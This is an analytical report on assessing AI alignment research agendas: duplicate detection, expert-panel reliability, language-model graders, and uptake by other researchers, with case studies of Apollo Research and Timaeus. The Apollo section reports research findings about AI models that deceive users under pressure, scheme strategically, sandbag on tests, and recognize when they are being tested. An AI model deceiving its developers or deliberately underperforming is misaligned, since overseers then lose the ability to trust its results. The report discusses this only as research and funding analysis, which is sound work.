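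The individual entries need checking too. The reviewers aren't specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. A commenter who appeared to speak for AE Studio, a company in the review, reported that all three outputs in its entry had correct links but invented titles. The commenter also said that a critique listed there didn't exist, and suspected that a language model was responsible. The reviewers replied that they had written the review themselves and had disclosed how they used language models. Invented titles wouldn't change the number of outputs counted, but they could mislead someone who used them to judge whether the work overlapped with their own.

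### The Alignment Project's grants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research around the world. It chose its first 60 grants from over 800 applications. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the grants' fields, and describes three of the projects.

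One grant goes to LawZero, the nonprofit behind Scientist AI. The project has two components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The review's map shows only two outputs for this agenda, but it has its own organization and now a grant from a £27 million fund. The low count could therefore mislead a new lead into assuming that nobody was working on the idea.

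Another project applies the economics of incentives and information to AI systems. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues want to model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences and what changes when its designers can make it forget. The closest agenda in the review, with 12 outputs, uses game theory to study how several AIs behave together. The two overlap in their mathematical tools, but their questions seem to be different.

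In the third project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimizer, a procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions training will reach with current optimizers. The new one should reach solutions with known probabilities, which might let researchers steer training away from misaligned ones. None of the agendas in the review is about designing optimizers. Work on learning dynamics, with 14 outputs, also concerns training, but researchers in that area mostly try to detect and interpret changes in a model as it learns.

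So at least two of the three projects look like additions to the map. But AISI chose these examples to illustrate the range of its portfolio, and its announcement doesn't break down the 60 projects by field. The other 57 could be equally unusual, or many of them could overlap. A grant to an economist also doesn't guarantee a new question, because researchers in different disciplines can rediscover the same result and describe it in different terms.

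### Searching for duplicates by text

The 74 agendas in the review form 2,701 pairs, too many for experts to compare by hand. Software could narrow them down. A language model can turn each description into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a program can then flag the pairs whose lists are most alike.

Even a fairly accurate program would raise mostly false alarms, because few pairs are real duplicates. Suppose 10 of the 2,701 pairs are duplicates, and the program catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 9 real duplicates and about 135 other pairs, so only about 6% of its warnings would be correct. That could still save a lot of work, since experts would read about 144 pairs instead of 2,701, but a funder shouldn't treat a high similarity score as proof of duplication.

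Some of these errors are hard to avoid. Rival methods on one question produce similar descriptions, as the two approaches to detecting deception do. A replication may have nearly the same text as the original. The scores could also miss a real duplicate when the two descriptions use different vocabulary, especially if one team comes from outside machine learning. Anyone using such scores in funding decisions would first have to measure these errors on pairs that experts had already judged.

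### Wasted effort or useful checks

Sparse coding is the most crowded interpretability agenda in the review, and its history partly supports both readings of a crowded area. Researchers use it to break a model's activations into "features", each of which is supposed to correspond to a concept. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, tens of millions of dollars went into interpretability after early successes with this kind of mapping in 2023. But by 2024–2025, different teams had mapped the same model and reported different results. A feature that researchers thought meant "God" might also respond to awe-inspiring text in general, or to text with no logical connection to God.

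Maps of the same model disagree, which nobody could have noticed if only one team had made a map. The second team was therefore worth having even if it asked the same question by the same method and didn't intend a replication. The case for many more such teams is weaker, because they all relied on the assumption that a model's concepts separate into clean features. More teams could expose a problem with that assumption, but they couldn't fix it by making more maps. The maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection, so comparing a map with a simple method was probably more useful than making another map.

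A made-up example shows how quickly repeated replications lose value. Suppose a published result has a 60% chance of being true, and an independent replication would succeed 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A successful replication raises the chance to 86%, and a failed one lowers it to 27%. A second success raises it only from 86% to 96%. If the second team reuses the first team's flawed data, its success may add no evidence. Extra teams can also raise the chance that somebody solves a hard problem, but each added team raises it by less.

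The 44 outputs on sparse coding come from a year when, according to the blog, the early hopes had already faded. Much of the effort was probably wasted if most of them made new maps by the standard method, but it was the right response to the disappointment if most tested the technique or tried to repair it. The count can't distinguish between these cases, so an assessor would have to read the papers and check whether the teams used independent data and code, whether their results could have disagreed, and whether anyone changed plans when they did disagree.

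Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave much more widely, was a new agenda in this edition of the review and already had 17 outputs. Teams that rush into a new area at the same time often can't know about each other, and an annual map comes out too late to help them. The reviewers are considering real-time updates, which would help with published work but not with projects that are still private.

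A training program could ask each new lead to name the team whose work is closest and say what the lead would do if that team succeeded first. A lead who answers "check whether the result holds on other models" is planning a replication. If the lead would have to look for a new project, the lead is competing with that team and should be able to explain why the problem needs another team. The program could then ask the other team the same question, since it may know of a third team doing similar work.

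## Expert panels

A map can show that nobody else is working on a question, but somebody still has to judge whether it is worth answering. A program can combine an expert panel's grades into quality weights, but the weights depend heavily on inter-rater reliability, which is how closely independent judges of the same work agree.

### How a panel would grade new agendas

Suppose a program wants to weight the agendas of 20 new research leads. It could recruit twelve judges and have four of them read each agenda, so that each judge reads six or seven. At least one of the four should be a specialist who can spot a method that won't work, and another should come from outside the area. At least one should have a different view of how AI would cause harm, because judges who all share a threat model will tend to approve of agendas that rest on it.

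Each lead would write a few pages in a fixed format, covering the questions, the method, the threat, the expected results and the team whose work is closest. The judges would then grade importance, chance of success, ability and marginal share separately. A scale from 1 to 5 is easy to use, but its highest grade is only five times its lowest. CAIS rated some topics as a hundred times as relevant as others, a difference that a five-point scale would mostly hide. Judges could instead compare each agenda's importance with that of a reference agenda they all know, and rate it as a tenth as great, equal or ten times as great.

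The program could hide the leads' names while judges grade an agenda's importance and chance of success, then reveal the names when judges grade the leads' ability. This would only partly work, because judges in a small field often recognize an agenda from its vocabulary. Judges also shouldn't grade their colleagues, co-authors, former students or direct competitors. Applying this rule strictly would exclude many of the best-informed people, so the program might let some of them comment without grading.

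The program then has to combine the grades. Suppose four judges value an agenda at 1, 10, 10 and 100 units. The average is about 30, but the median is 10. If each judge is equally likely to be right, the average is the expected value, and the program should use it even though three of the four judges gave a much lower number. The median protects better against one careless or overexcited judge. Neither method is right for every panel, but the program should choose one before it sees the grades.

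### Panels at MATS and the UK AI Security Institute

In its winter 2023/24 program, MATS had ten alumni grade the scholars' research plans. A plan could earn up to 20 points for its threat model, 40 for its theory of change and 40 for its planned activities and outputs. The median scores were 15, 32 and 32 on these parts and 76 out of 100 overall. MATS used the grades to give feedback, to measure success internally and occasionally to help decide who could join the extension.

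The grades show that most scholars could write a reasonable plan, but they wouldn't work as quality weights. Because the rubric adds points instead of multiplying them, a plan with no credible threat could still score 80, which is above the median. Under the four-factor formula, an agenda with an importance of 0 is worth 0 however good its schedule is. The rubric also gives no points for marginal share.

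MATS's panel for choosing mentors had much more influence on which agendas grew. For the winter 2024–25 program, MATS received 87 applications from prospective mentors. They asked for 223 scholars in total, and MATS expected to have places for 80. MATS listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and formed the panel from the 12 who were available. These advisors came from research nonprofits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. The median application had four reviewers, mostly people who knew the applicant's area, and one late application had a single reviewer.

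MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. It accepted some with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it suspected that its advisors were biased. For neglected areas, it gave special attention to specialists' ratings. It also considered advisors' conflicts of interest and their confidence in each rating. MATS had planned for 80 scholars and accepted 77.

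The middle band is sensible because an average of four ratings is imprecise. Suppose advisors' ratings of the same applicant typically differ from the true average by 1.5 points. The average of four ratings would then have a standard error of 0.75, and with a single cutoff at 7, an applicant who deserved a 6.5 would pass by luck about a quarter of the time.

MATS described this as a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisors, advisors choose mentors, mentors choose scholars, and scholars often choose their projects. It kept individual ratings confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the advisors agreed. One reader objected that totals by type of employer are of very little use in deciding whether to trust a panel, and said MATS should publish the advisors' names. This would let readers see which schools of thought the panel included, though advisors might then be less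 frank about people they work with.

The Alignment Project also relies on experts, but only after an earlier selection. UK AISI assessed all 800-plus applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their theories of change, plans and budgets. Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals in depth, a moderation board considered them, and 60 of the 101 received funding. The first, quicker assessment eliminated about seven in eight applications, so an unusual agenda was most at risk there.

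The help with proposals makes reviewers less likely to reject a good idea because its author writes badly. But it also makes research leads harder to grade, because a theory of change that the staff helped to sharpen is weaker evidence that the lead could have produced one alone.

### A survey of 53 specialists

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to grade research areas instead of teams. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers on those areas. Of these, 53 (about 10%) responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the broad categories they knew and rated the areas within them.

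They answered two questions about each area on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For importance, they said whether solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they said whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers averaged the answers and multiplied the two averages:

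promise = importance × tractability

The highest possible score is 25. The table shows the top six areas and, in the last column, the score each would have if one person had rated its importance one point lower.

| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise | With one rating a point lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 19.83 |
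| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | 18.78 |
| Evaluations for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 | 19.13 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 19.23 |
| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 | 18.06 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 | 18.33 |

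Only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had chosen "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have fallen to third place. The same change by one of the four people who rated deception evaluations would have lowered that area's score from 20.19 to 19.13, tying it with cyber evaluations in fifth place.

The areas with more raters have steadier scores, but their ranks are still uncertain. Monitoring of AI agents had nine raters and was one of the five areas with the most agreement among raters. Its score has a standard error of about 1.4, calculated from the published variances and assuming that errors in importance and tractability are unrelated. One standard error in either direction covers the scores ranked second to eighth.

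O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional and ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many. They left 29 areas out of the ranking, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, because too few people had rated them. They say they limited their list of the 15 most promising areas to those averaging at least 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 score below 4 on tractability.

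Even with many more raters, the rankings would have another problem. People rated only the categories they chose, so a category with lenient raters will rank above an equally good one with strict raters. Many of the people invited had also written papers on the areas they rated, which might have made them generous. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check. The ratings weren't uniformly generous, though. The three people who chose to rate areas in the theory of deep learning gave several of them an importance between 2 and 2.7.

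The wording of the questions also affects the scores. Somebody who strongly agrees that an area would significantly reduce severe harm may have in mind an accident that kills 200 people or a catastrophe that kills everyone, and the answer counts as 5 either way. Promise runs from 4.67 to 21.25 across the 76 ranked areas, but that ratio of about 4.5 is a poor measure of how much more valuable the best areas are than the worst. The tractability question favors work that can show measurable progress within two years, so it is unsurprising that evaluation and monitoring did well and theory did badly. Access control for models had an importance of 4.75, tied for the third highest, but ranked 44th because its tractability was only 2.75.

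### From a ranking of areas to a particular team

A funder can't weight a team by the promise of its area, because an incompetent team in the top area may be worth nothing and an excellent team may have found the one useful question in a low-ranked area. The scores also don't change when new teams arrive. If fifty groups moved into the top area because of the survey, it would still score 21.25, even though a fifty-first group would probably add little.

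It can also be hard to decide which area a team belongs to. Anchor Research, which studies how AI agents drift from their goals over long runs, could belong under monitoring of AI agents, which ranked fourth. It could equally belong under long-term ethical consistency, which includes preventing drift but had too few raters to be ranked. TamperSec's hardware clearly fits under tamper-proofing, which ranked 48th, but that area's seven raters disagreed more than those of almost any other area, so the rank is uncertain even for the area itself. Netholabs works toward whole-brain emulation, which also had too few raters to be ranked.

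The survey is more useful as a source of questions for a panel. If a research lead proposes work in an area that specialists rated important but intractable, they should be able to explain what has changed since early 2025 or why their team's approach avoids the usual obstacle.

### How closely judges agree

The best-known experiments on agreement come from NeurIPS, where reviewers judge finished papers. In 2014, the organizers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, without telling either which papers they shared. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each accepted a little over a quarter of the papers and rejected about half of those the other accepted. Two committees that each picked a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on about 38%, so the real committees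 did only somewhat better than chance. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective.

The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was several times larger. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin, Liang and Wortman Vaughan, 2023) reports that two committees judged the same 882 papers and disagreed on 23%. As in the first experiment, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the organizers had rerun the process. The committees agreed much more often on which papers to reject. A panel like this can therefore screen out weak work fairly well, but is much less reliable at choosing the best few from a strong group.

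Reviewers may agree even less about agendas than about papers, because a paper includes results and an agenda mostly contains promises. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 cancer research applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in panels modeled on the agency's own. Before the reviewers met to discuss the applications, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than two reviewers' scores for different applications, and the estimated reliability was zero. Reviewers who listed more weaknesses did give worse scores, so their scores were consistent with their own critiques. But they differed in which weaknesses they saw and how heavily they counted them.

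This result is less damning than it looks, because NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications. Judges who can easily tell a good proposal from a bad one may still be unable to rank 25 good ones. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) made this objection in *When Zero May Not Be Zero*, showing that reliability can drop to zero when a study includes only the top of the range. A program that grades its own graduates has a similar problem. MATS accepted only about 15% of applicants to its winter 2023/24 research phase, so a panel grading its alumni would be comparing people who had already passed a demanding selection.

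Figures from MATS's own cohorts offer similar evidence. *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis* (2026) and its companion write-ups use several years of the program's data, but they have no named author and are not on MATS's website, so their origin is uncertain and they need confirmation before anyone relies on them. One companion, *Part D — Convergent & exploratory analyses*, compares the grades of fellows' research plans with mentors' evaluations of the fellows. The correlation was about 0.23 in one cohort, 0.11 in the next and 0.06 in the one after that, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Some gap is expected because the graders assessed a document and the mentors assessed a person. Still, a program that used plan grades as quality weights would get a very different order from one that used mentors' evaluations.

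Separate criteria don't guarantee separate judgments either. MATS mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the program's mission. *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in these ratings, compared with 25% if the four had been unrelated. This could be a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every grade, or fellows who are good at one of these things may also be good at the others. The ratings can't distinguish between the two explanations. A halo effect would be a problem for a panel that multiplies its grades, because a judge with a good overall impression of a lead would raise all four factors and count the same impression four times. Having different judges grade different factors would reduce the problem.

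### Whether judges penalize novel proposals

To build a set of research agendas that don't all fail for the same reason, a program needs judges who can recognize a good unusual idea. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl (2016) tested this with an experiment in a grant competition at a medical school. They randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 researchers, who each graded 15, for a total of 2,130 grades. They measured novelty by checking whether a proposal combined subject keywords that earlier papers had not combined.

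In an experiment that randomly assigned judges to proposals, highly novel proposals got lower scores. So did proposals close to a judge's own expertise, perhaps because specialists notice more problems. Because of the random assignment, these results are unlikely to come from certain judges choosing certain proposals. The lower scores for novel work weren't necessarily a mistake, since unusual projects may fail more often. The experiment didn't measure how the projects turned out, so it doesn't show whether panel scores predict later results.

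These medical researchers gave low grades to proposals close to their own expertise. For AI safety, this complicates the usual conflict-of-interest worry that specialists will favor their own area. Both can happen, because someone may promote their area when asked how much money it deserves and still be hard on another team's proposal within it. If a panel used specialists for familiar agendas and outsiders for strange ones, it could even favor the strange ones by accident. Each agenda should therefore get a similar mix of judges who work close to its topic and judges who don't.

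A penalty for novelty would also work against Kidd's aim of decorrelated failure modes, because it would tend to remove agendas that don't rely on the standard approach. MATS's use of its middle band allows for this. UK AISI's innovation criterion may too, but an innovative agenda can still depend on the same assumption as everyone else's.

### What more judges, calibration and comparisons can repair

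Random differences between judges shrink when a program averages more of them. If r is the typical correlation between two judges' grades, the reliability of an average over k judges is:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.2 between judges, four judges give a reliability of 0.5. It takes 16 judges to reach 0.8 and 36 to reach 0.9. If the correlation is zero, as it appeared to be among the NIH applications, adding judges will not improve reliability.

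Large panels take up a lot of reviewers' time. If a careful review takes two hours, 16 reviews of each of 60 agendas would take 1,920 hours, about a year of full-time work by people who could otherwise do research. A program could start with four judges per agenda and add more only for agendas near a decision cutoff.

Calibration corrects for strict and lenient judges. Every judge grades the same few agendas before starting on the others, and the program adjusts the grades of anyone who is consistently high or low. O'Brien's survey would have benefited from a few areas that every rater graded, because this adjustment is impossible when raters of different areas have none in common. Judges can also discuss why they graded a shared agenda differently, which may reveal that one read "importance" as the size of the risk and another as the quality of the work. They should submit their grades before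 this discussion, because the most confident judge may otherwise sway the others.

In pairwise comparison, judges say only which of two agendas is better, so it doesn't matter whether somebody's 7 is another person's 5. Sixty agendas form 1,770 pairs, but judges can compare a fraction of them and let a statistical model fill in the order. A standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agenda a strength v:

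probability that judges prefer A to B = v(A) ÷ (v(A) + v(B))

If judges prefer A to B three times out of four, the model gives A three times the strength of B. This ratio measures how consistently judges prefer A, not how much better A is, so it is not a quality weight. If A is slightly better in an obvious way, everyone may choose it, and the ratio will be enormous. A program that needs weights has to ask judges how many times as valuable A is as B. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a version of this question when it has its recommenders estimate how much successive amounts of funding would be worth.

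### When experts disagree about where the risk comes from

None of these methods can settle a disagreement about the danger itself. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, respondents disagreed most about building AI systems whose safety people can verify. Twelve people rated the importance of this area, and their average was 3.92. Hardly anyone held the mildly favorable view that this average suggests, because the published average and variance are possible only if seven or eight people strongly agreed that the area was important and three or four disagreed or strongly disagreed.

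Adding judges to a panel makes its average scores more precise, but the averages still depend on the mix of views among the judges invited. In a hypothetical panel, half the members think the main danger is AI systems that deceive their developers, and half think it is people who misuse AI. An agenda on detecting deception gets 9 out of 10 from the first group and 2 from the second, while an agenda on better testing methods gets 6 and 5, so both average 5.5. If the first group made up 70% of the panel, the deception agenda would average 6.9 and the testing agenda 5.7, whether the panel had ten judges or a thousand.

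The program can learn more by asking every judge to grade each agenda's usefulness twice, first assuming that deception is the main danger and then assuming that misuse is. Judges who disagree about the danger may still agree on these grades. If they settle on 9 and 2 for the deception agenda and 6 and 5 for the testing agenda, a funder who sees a 30% chance that deception is the main danger can value the agendas at 4.1 and 5.3. Another funder can use the same grades with a different probability.

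This doesn't reveal which funder is right, and the funder still needs a reason for the 30%. But it shows the disagreement that an average would hide. It also shows when an agenda with mixed grades would be a good hedge. A portfolio of only agendas that nobody dislikes might not include the best response to any of the dangers.

### Language models as graders

A language model can read hundreds of proposals cheaply, so it could give a program more grades than the program could pay a human panel to produce. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) tested whether models and human experts could predict which of two competing research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas in language processing, a model trained for the task and given a tool for finding relevant papers was right 64.4% of the time, while human experts were right 48.9%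 of the time, which is about chance. Over the full test set of 1,585 pairs, the system reached 77%. Models available at the time did no better than chance without special training, but newer models are much stronger and might do better.

The study is encouraging about judging the chance of success, one of the four factors. It doesn't address importance, because a benchmark can show which of two methods works better but not whether either would reduce risk from AI. The test also requires two ideas with the same goal. New safety agendas often have different goals, and many have no benchmark.

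MATS used a language model to screen people for its summer 2026 cohort. Screening people is a different task from grading agendas, but it gives some idea of what to expect from a model's grades. According to *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, from the same unsigned collection, the model read each application with a description of a stream and recommended whether the applicant should advance. The mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted.

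| Recommendation | Applicant–stream pairs | Ranked by mentors | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Reject (lean or strong) | 803 | 6 | 0.7% |
| All | 9,143 | 257 | 2.8% |

The model recommended advancing 91% of all pairs, so a program that advanced the same number at random would have included about 91% of the pairs that mentors ranked. The model's recommendations included 97.7% of them, which the write-up treats as a success. Mentors ranked 3.0% of the pairs it recommended advancing, only slightly more than the 2.8% they ranked overall. The stronger labels were more informative, since mentors ranked people with a "strong advance" almost three times as often as those with a "lean advance". Even this difference may overstate the model's skill, because the mentors could see its recommendations.

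Language models' scores for applicants' research, technical and soft skills were moderately useful. *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* reports that, among 480 applicants who had passed the earlier stages, an applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher combined score than one they didn't rank about 67% of the time. Weighting all five scores equally worked just as well as using the weights MATS had chosen. In the whole applicant pool, the figure was 82%, but that is partly circular because a low score could keep an applicant from reaching the mentors.

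Sixteen runs of the same language model share most of their errors, so they aren't equivalent to a large panel. Their average can look very stable while being wrong in the same direction each time. A model may also favor proposals that resemble the published work it was trained on, and leads will learn to write for the model if its grades affect their funding. A program can test for some of this by giving the model agendas that experts have already graded, then rewording them without changing the plan. If the rewording changes a grade much, the model is partly grading the prose.

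A model also needs a threat model, an account of how AI could cause harm, before it can grade an agenda's importance. If its instructions describe AI systems that deceive their developers, it will tend to grade deception research higher. Whoever writes the instructions therefore has as much influence over the ranking as someone who chooses every judge on a human panel. A program could run the model once for each threat model, compare the rankings, and have human judges read the agendas whose ranks change most.

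## Later uptake by other researchers

A panel has to judge a new agenda from its plan, but a few years later a program can check whether people outside the team have used the team's results, tools or ideas. This evidence doesn't depend on the program's choice of judges, because every outside user decided the work was worth some effort. The amount of effort varies widely. A researcher can add a citation in seconds without reading the paper, while a company that has an outside team test its models must give that team access to unreleased systems.

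### Forms of uptake, from weakest to strongest

| Form of uptake | Where an assessor can find it | How soon it can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Passing citation: another paper mentions the work as background | Citation databases | Months |
| Replication: another team repeats a study to check it | Papers and forum posts | Weeks for a cheap experiment, years for an expensive one |
| Building on the result: another paper's method or argument depends on it | The text of the citing paper | A year or more |
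| Outside use of a tool: other people run the team's software or tests | Methods sections and code repositories | A year or more |
| Adoption by an AI developer in testing or training | System cards, in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests | A year or more, and often never |

The order roughly follows how much a researcher using the work would lose if it turned out to be wrong. An assessor has to record the outcome of each replication, because a failed one also counts as attention but lowers the value of the original result. Adoption by a developer is a limited measure because only a few companies train the most advanced models, and an agenda in theory or governance could be very valuable without ever appearing in a system card.

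Most citations are weak evidence of uptake because they mention a work without using or extending it. In *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015) labeled about 450 citations in computational linguistics and found that the citing paper used or extended the cited work in only about 15% of them.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research and Timaeus are useful to compare because their founders attended the same MATS cohort, in winter 2022–23, and started their organizations within about five months of each other. Apollo's chief executive says on MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn* page that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Founders need to know and trust each other, and the program let them watch each other's research before committing to anything. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, calls MATS his "number one recommendation" in a call for applications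 from MATS, which is strong praise but not a claim that Timaeus depended on the program.

Apollo started in May 2023 and studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers don't want. Early uptake of its work was quick but weak. For the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, the team built a demonstration in which a language model deceived its users under pressure. In its first-year review, Apollo Research (2024) lists references to the demonstration by the BBC, by Bloomberg, and by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in a statement to a US Senate forum.

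Developers began using Apollo Research's tests about 14 months after Apollo started. Its *Scheming research* page lists 16 system cards from August 2024 to July 2026. Twelve are from OpenAI (GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol), three from Anthropic and one from Meta. Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 deceived strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied, and that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't seem to pose a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. It declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo compiled the list itself, but developers' documents support it. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card has a section on Apollo's evaluations in its discussion of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

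Three companies decided to trust Apollo, and one of them, OpenAI, renewed that decision many times, so the sixteen entries are not sixteen separate decisions. The renewals are still some evidence, since OpenAI could have stopped.

Apollo Research has also worked on training. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes how the two organizations built test environments together and tried a method for reducing scheming. Apollo reports that the method significantly reduced covert misbehavior but did not eliminate it, and that the results were harder to interpret because the models were getting better at recognizing tests. This joint experiment is weaker uptake than routine use of the method on released models would be.

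The plan for six Apollo researchers to work inside OpenAI would go further than testing finished models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relies on TechCrunch, OpenAI may withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, but it agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavorable. OpenAI can also limit the evidence Apollo publishes, so outsiders may learn Apollo's conclusions without being able to check them.

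Apollo Research has doubts about the tests that developers adopted. On its *All Science Papers* page, the team says it finds it hard to draw clear real-world recommendations from them. Apollo's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) makes such evaluations its second priority, behind research on how scheming might arise in future systems. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as that year's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. So developers were still using these tests after Apollo had ranked other work above them. A developer may value an outside test partly because it reassures customers and regulators, so even adoption by developers, the strongest form of uptake, doesn't prove that a research agenda reduces risk.

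### Timaeus

Timaeus began in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. It applies singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behavior. Its main measure is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, which describes how much freedom a trained model's parameters have. Take all the settings near the trained one whose loss (error) is within a small amount ε of the minimum. Ignoring a slowly changing logarithmic factor, the volume they fill shrinks as ε gets smaller:

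volume ∝ ε^λ

If the data fix all d parameters, λ is d/2. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give an example of a lower value, a model with two parameters, u and v, and loss (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the data fix only one direction, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

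Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), by Edmund Lau and colleagues, therefore introduced an estimator that moves the parameters around at random near their trained values and measures how much the loss rises:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss after the moves − original loss)

Here n is the number of data points, and β sets how strongly the procedure favors settings with low loss.

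Researchers with no listed affiliation to Timaeus have used this work in several ways. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) mentions the estimator to show that learning coefficients matter beyond pure mathematics, but its theorems would probably be the same without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, explains the local learning coefficient in an appendix. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys research on how a model's internal mechanisms form during training. MATS credits Hoogland with developing the developmental interpretability agenda, so the survey is an example of other researchers taking up an idea.

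Other researchers have run the estimator. Two of the studies concern grokking, in which a model first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) applies the estimator in five experiments, with step sizes that differ by a factor of 300, so users evidently have to adjust it to each task. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derived exact formulas for λ in simple networks and found that estimates of λ tracked when a network began to generalize. Their paper depends heavily on the LLC, so it clearly counts as building on the work.

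Two teams checked the estimator and got mixed results. In *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026), Shirodkar and Narayanan ran Timaeus's software on 14 small models with known values of λ. After they calibrated the settings against those values, the estimates averaged 99% of the true value. But on a transformer that does modular addition, the estimates failed to separate models of different widths, even with nine times as much computation. They were proposing their own measure that needs less computation, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses.

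Ji and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They used interventions, such as switching off a component, to find the circuit the model uses to match brackets. They then compared each component's causal effect with the shape of the loss around its parameters at 154 points in training. Changes in the two measures had a median correlation of 0.51, although much of this was a trend shared by the whole model. They also found that the standard estimator, at its usual settings, moves each parameter by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. With much tighter settings, the result depends only on the user's initial assumptions. In early 2025, Timaeus reported that scaling its techniques to billions of parameters had removed its main concerns about their practicality. Ji and colleagues' result suggests that this was too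 optimistic, at least for estimates on single components.

Also, only some of the uptake of the LLC counts as uptake of Timaeus's work. The original paper appeared in August 2023, two months before Timaeus existed, but Timaeus describes it as its own foundational work. It would be a mistake to credit every citation of that paper to Hoogland's time at MATS. Use of the software that Timaeus maintains is easier to attribute.

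No developer is known to use the LLC in its testing or training. In early 2025, Timaeus hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months. It had also begun two projects with UK AISI, including one on whether the LLC could show that a model's good test score came from memorization. In 2026, Timaeus joined researchers from UK AISI's alignment team to form a new nonprofit, Resolution. Resolution, whose founders include Timaeus's leaders, said in its announcement that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports its funding, but a grant doesn't count as uptake here because a funder doesn't have to use the research.

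### How the two teams compare

| Form of uptake | Apollo Research | Timaeus |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions | Press and a statement to a US Senate forum, 2023 | Mathematics papers and reviews, 2025–2026 |
| Outside checks | Not traced | Two in 2026, with mixed results |
| Building on the work | Joint study with OpenAI, 2025 | Cullen and colleagues, 2026 |
| Tools in outside use | Test environments built with OpenAI, 2025 | LLC estimator, 2025–2026 |
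| Adoption by developers | Tests of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models, 2024–2026 | None known |

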